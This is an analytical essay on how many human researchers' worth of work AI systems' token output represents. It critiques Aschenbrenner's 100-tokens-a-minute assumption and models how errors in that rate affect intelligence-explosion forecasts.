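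The AI researcher Ege Erdil objects to treating the speed of a model's output as the speed of its thinking. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post written when GPT-4 was a leading model, he calculated that a typical model couldn't write more than about 50 tokens a second in sequence, which is 3,000 a minute, or 30 times Aschenbrenner's human rate. But in the comments, Erdil denied that this made the model a faster thinker. A model with fewer layers writes faster but worse, and a program that picks tokens at random is even faster. GPT-4 took longer to produce each token than GPT-3.5 did, yet Erdil thought it fair to say that GPT-4 "thinks faster" on anything difficult.

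Another commenter answered that speed still has a clear meaning on tasks that both a person and a machine can do, because we can time them. By that test, the language models of the day were 10 to 100 times faster than people. Erdil replied that a pocket calculator would then think faster than GPT-4. The commenter accepted this for arithmetic and proposed comparing people and AI on the harder tasks that both can do. For example, an AI that can do research by itself should be compared with human researchers on how fast it does research.

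The commenter's proposal is the better basis for counting workers, because an employer choosing between a person and a machine has a particular job in mind. But it means giving up on a single rate for all work. The machine can also be slower than a person. Erdil's example was chess in 1997, when programs on ordinary computers could match the best players only if they had orders of magnitude more time.

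Erdil himself preferred to compare computing power. He put the brain at about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a leading language model at 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations per token. On those figures, a brain could run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, or 60,000 to 600,000 a minute, which is at least 600 times Aschenbrenner's rate for human thought. Epoch AI made a similar calculation for OpenAI's chips and got about 100,000 round-the-clock workers. It describes this as 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million workers, is only 70 times larger and counts workers on eight-hour days. The method relies on a very uncertain figure for the brain and assumes that a model needs as many operations as a brain to do the same work.

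### Work the AI can't finish

Dividing tokens by human hours is meaningful only if the AI completes the task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test of whether models could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the published technique, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Their best attempts achieved at most 15% of that technique's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time.

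Dividing the tokens a model used by the hours the human researchers worked would not give the tokens needed for an hour of their work, because the model left the job unfinished. Seven times as many tokens would not necessarily complete the remaining 85%.

METR's NanoGPT experiment shows why. From interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,400 of labour, to gain each further 1% of speed. The agents it tested stopped being better value than a person at budgets between zero and $3,000, which would pay a person for 20 hours at most. METR attributes this to agents finding only certain kinds of improvement. Once an agent has used those up, running it again adds little, while people continue to find others.

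GPT-5, the model in Epoch AI's digital-worker estimate, made no real progress on NanoGPT. Its apparent gains were random variation between training runs and disappeared when METR retested them. GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens to complete one of METR's one-hour software tasks, but there is no equivalent figure for NanoGPT because it never achieved a real improvement. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did.

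Partial success is harder to convert into hours. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with an average score of 65%. That doesn't mean they saved 65% of the hours, because somebody has to find and fix what is wrong or missing, which for some tasks could take as long as starting again.

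## How far the forecasts depend on the figure

GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour a task would take a human, or about 1,700 to 17,000 tokens a minute. That is 17 to 167 times Aschenbrenner's human rate of 100 tokens a minute, and the number of human-equivalents falls in proportion. His 100 million round-the-clock researchers become 6 million at the lower rate and 600,000 at the higher.

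Even 600,000 would far outnumber the people they would join. If a leading laboratory has 300 researchers, 600,000 is 2,000 times as many. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier laboratories have around 10,000 staff in total, not all of them researchers, and 600,000 is 60 times that. Aschenbrenner's fleet would do the work of only 300 people if an AI system needed 2 billion tokens to do one hour of human work.

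Aschenbrenner's forecast also requires the new workforce to be large enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. In *Situational Awareness* he guesses that a laboratory might need thousands of researchers within four years to keep up its current pace, and 600,000 is also far more than that. All this assumes that an automated researcher in 2027 would use tokens at the rate GPT-5 did on software tasks, which is also a guess.

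### How long growth takes to make up the difference

If the AI workforce is growing quickly, a count that is too high today will be correct before long. The delay depends on the size of the error and the rate of growth:

delay in years = ln(error) ÷ ln(growth per year)

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the number of AI researchers of a given ability that the world's chips can run could grow 25-fold a year. At that rate, about 10 months of growth would offset a 17-fold error in the figure, and about 19 months would offset a 167-fold error.

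The 25-fold annual growth is the product of two trends. Chip capacity for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of capacity runs about ten times as many copies as the year before. The evidence for the tenfold gain comes mostly from prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about 4 cents.

A factor of ten is probably too high. Prices fall partly because chips get cheaper, and the 2.5-fold growth in capacity already includes some of that. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite two scaling results in support, but one of them implies that halving the cost of running a model takes four times the effective training compute. Effective training compute grows about tenfold a year, so running costs would fall only about threefold a year.

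Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates and gets efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Combined with the growth in chips, that makes about 6-fold a year. The table shows the delay at different rates of growth:

| Growth per year | Basis | Delay for a 17-fold error | Delay for a 167-fold error |
|---|---|---|---|
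| 25-fold | MacAskill and Moorhouse, current trends | 10 months | 19 months |
| 12-fold | MacAskill and Moorhouse, slower scenario | 14 months | 25 months |
| 6-fold | Tadepalli's efficiency growth, plus more chips | 18 months | 33 months |
| 5-fold | MacAskill and Moorhouse, cautious case | 21 months | 38 months |
| 2.5-fold | More chips only | 3 years | 5.6 years |

The 5-fold case comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario in which AI matches human researchers only after power shortages have stopped training runs from growing. In the bottom row, a forecast of 100 million researchers in 2027 would come true in the early 2030s, or never if growth stopped altogether.

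The bottom row also fits Aschenbrenner's own assumptions best. The faster rates apply if the model's ability stays fixed and every gain in efficiency is used to run more copies. He expected companies to run the best model available, at about the same price per token. The number of copies would then grow only as fast as the chips do, although each copy would become more capable.

### From headcount to progress

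A hundred times as many researchers will make less than a hundred times as much progress, because some will duplicate each other's work. Economists represent this by raising headcount to the power λ, the parallel-labour exponent. If λ is 0.5, a 100-fold error in headcount becomes a 10-fold error in effective research effort.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use 0.6, and say they know of no good evidence about the value. Their model also includes the computing power that researchers need for experiments:

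research effort = (labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5)^0.6

Suppose that the number of researchers rises while experiment compute stays fixed. The exponent on headcount is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, and a 100-fold error in headcount changes the pace of progress only 4-fold. Davidson and Houlden consider values of this combined exponent from 0.15 to 0.6. Applied to a laboratory with 300 human researchers, their range gives the following speed-ups:

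| Round-the-clock human-equivalents | Exponent 0.15 | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million (Aschenbrenner) | 7 times | 45 times | 2,100 times |
| 6 million | 4 times | 20 times | 380 times |
| 600,000 | 3 times | 10 times | 96 times |

The exponent matters more here than the token rate. Aschenbrenner predicted that automated researchers would make progress ten times faster, and in the middle column even 600,000 of them are enough for that. But he expected the tenfold speed-up to come from a million times more research effort, which implies a lower exponent of one sixth. At that value, correcting the headcount reduces the speed-up from 10 times to between 4 and 6. The decade of algorithmic progress that he expected within a year would then take about 19 to 28 months, though he called the tenfold figure conservative.

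An exponent of 0.3 may make the forecasts look too robust. Davidson and Houlden treat extra copies differently from extra speed, because a researcher who thinks faster doesn't duplicate anybody's work. In their calculation, 30 times as many researchers speed up progress 2.8 times, while researchers who think 30 times faster speed it up 5.5 times. An error in the human token rate is an error about speed, because the chips determine how many copies run and how fast each one writes, and the human rate only determines how much work a copy does in an hour compared with a person. The right exponent would then be 0.5, so a 17-fold error in the rate would change the pace of progress 4-fold, and a 167-fold error would change it 13-fold.

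Davidson and Houlden's forecast starts from AI that replaces each researcher with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times faster. Multiplying the estimated effect of the extra researchers by that of the faster thinking gives a speed-up of 15 times. Other methods, including surveys of AI researchers, gave mostly similar or higher figures, but Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32. In their model, halving this initial speed-up makes everything afterwards take twice as long, but doesn't affect whether progress then accelerates or fades. That depends on whether each doubling of cumulative research effort at least doubles the quality of the software.

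Tadepalli reaches a similar result with a different model. He treats the number of researchers that a unit of computing power is worth as a constant, and it cancels out of the condition for an intelligence explosion. The condition then depends only on how fast AI becomes more efficient, how fast it takes over new research tasks, and how fast research inputs grow. The explosion happened in 49% of his simulations, and changing the human token rate wouldn't alter that percentage.

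### Work that AI can't do, and experiments it has to wait for

Headcount matters even less if AI can do only part of a researcher's job. In Tadepalli's model, research tasks complement each other, so the ones that only people can do hold back the rest. His formula gives these results for a laboratory with 300 human researchers, at his central value for how easily one task can stand in for another:

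- If AI can do half the tasks, 100 million human-equivalents raise the laboratory's research capacity 5.9-fold, and 600,000 raise it 5.8-fold.
- At 90% of tasks, the increases are 360-fold and 250-fold.
- At 99%, they are 68,000-fold and 1,800-fold.

So a 167-fold error in the rate makes almost no difference until AI can do nearly everything, and a large difference after that. This calculation leaves out duplicated work and scarce experiment compute, which could reduce the later effect.

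Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that laboratories are short of computing power for experiments rather than short of researchers. It quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that the Gemini programme would go about five times faster with ten times the compute. It adds that automated researchers would need the same chips as the experiments. It concludes that a laboratory should run no copies of these researchers if their ideas were no better than those of the best human researchers.

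The number of tokens an AI researcher needs for a task determines how much chip time it takes away from experiments. At Aschenbrenner's rate, an hour of human work would occupy an H100 for 14 seconds, assuming the 1.6 million tokens per chip-hour implied by Epoch AI's 2025 estimates. At GPT-5's measured token use, it would take between 4 and 38 minutes. A laboratory could ignore 14 seconds, but the longer times would noticeably reduce the chip time left for experiments. The loss would still be modest if the extra thinking prevented a failed experiment that would have tied up hundreds of chips.

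Aschenbrenner's reply to the objection relies on that kind of saving. He accepts that compute for experiments is the main bottleneck, but reports that colleagues at AI laboratories thought most projects could use 3 to 10 times less compute by avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments. His friend James Bradbury had argued to him that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning yet contribute little to progress at the frontier because they lack chips. Aschenbrenner answers that most of them were working on other problems and didn't know what the laboratories had already learned. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from this example how much each one matters.

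### Estimates that avoid a token rate

Forecasters were estimating the number of AI workers before anyone proposed the figure of 100 tokens per minute. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts that in 2020 Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Her report, usually called Bio Anchors, uses the human brain's computation to estimate how much an equally capable AI would need.

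Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used the report to estimate how many copies of such a system its developer could run. He assumed that training it would take 10³⁰ operations and running it 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run the system for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years, or several hundred million copies working for a year each.

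Instead of a token rate, the division uses an equally uncertain estimate of the computing power needed to run one copy. Karnofsky's estimate was about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and using hers with the same amount of training computation would reduce the number of copies to about 30 million. His estimate of 10¹⁴ operations a second is equivalent to 6,000 tokens a minute at the 10¹² operations per token that Davidson assumed for GPT-4. That is 60 times Aschenbrenner's rate and within the range measured for GPT-5.

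Cotra's report uses a unit that resembles a human token rate, the "subjective second", which measures the data a model processes by how long a person would need to take it in. For text, converting subjective seconds into tokens requires a reading speed. At 238 words a minute, one subjective second is about five tokens. The unit helps to estimate the cost of training, but Karnofsky bases the cost of running each copy on the brain, so a different reading speed wouldn't change that cost.

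Forecasts that don't use tokens can still be wrong for other reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra and Davidson both underestimated how fast effective compute would grow.

The two Forethought papers don't use a human token rate either. Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 copies running at 30 times human speed replace each researcher, then check this against an estimate of the brain's computing speed. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a laboratory with 10²¹ could run a million human-equivalents. That is about the 900,000 needed to replace 1,000 researchers at this rate.

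MacAskill and Moorhouse mention tokens only when they compare prices. A fall from $20 to 4 cents per million tokens is 500-fold however many tokens a person thinks in a minute. They start from the point where AI research effort equals human research effort, and consider how fast AI effort grows after that. Their illustration assumes 100,000 AI researchers, which would match the world's roughly ten million human researchers in 17 months if their number grew 25-fold a year.

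### Where the rate does matter

A forecast of when AI labour will match human labour needs an exchange rate between tokens and working hours. Suppose the half of Aschenbrenner's 2027 fleet that he doesn't set aside for experiments did only research. At 100 tokens a minute, it would equal 100 million human researchers, ten times the ten million there are. At GPT-5's measured token use, it would equal 6 million or 600,000, depending on the estimate. If AI labour grows 25-fold a year, it would match the human researchers almost nine months before the fleet is complete on the first assumption, and two to ten months after on the others. If it grows 6-fold a year, the gap between the earliest and latest dates widens from 19 months to 33.

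Counts of workers in the near term are more sensitive still, because there is no time for growth to make up the difference. Epoch AI's median of 19 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI dates from about September 2025. To bring it forward to December 2026, suppose that chip capacity grew at MacAskill and Moorhouse's 2.5-fold a year and efficiency at Tadepalli's 2.5-fold. Over 15 months, the extra chips alone would raise output to 60 trillion tokens a day. With the efficiency gains as well, OpenAI could produce 190 trillion tokens a day from a model as good as GPT-5. This projection gives the following numbers of eight-hour workers:

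| Tokens per human hour | September 2025 | December 2026, more chips | December 2026, more chips and better efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 (Aschenbrenner) | 400 million | 1.2 billion | 3.9 billion |
| 100,000 (GPT-5, low) | 24 million | 75 million | 240 million |
| 1 million (GPT-5, high) | 2.4 million | 7.5 million | 24 million |

At Aschenbrenner's rate, OpenAI's chips would be equivalent to more than the world's workforce by the end of 2026, but at the high end of GPT-5's measured token use, they would be equivalent to the workforce of one medium-sized country. Both estimates cover only the tasks that GPT-5 could do, and newer models may use more or fewer tokens on those tasks.

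The cost of an hour's work varies just as widely. Epoch AI's estimate is $1 to $10, while Aschenbrenner's rate gives 6 cents at the same token price. Fifteen months of Tadepalli's efficiency growth would lower Epoch AI's range to between 30 cents and $3, and Aschenbrenner's figure to about 2 cents. All of these costs are low for an employer who pays a software engineer $75 an hour. The engineer's time may be the larger expense, since six minutes spent checking the AI's work would cost $7.50.
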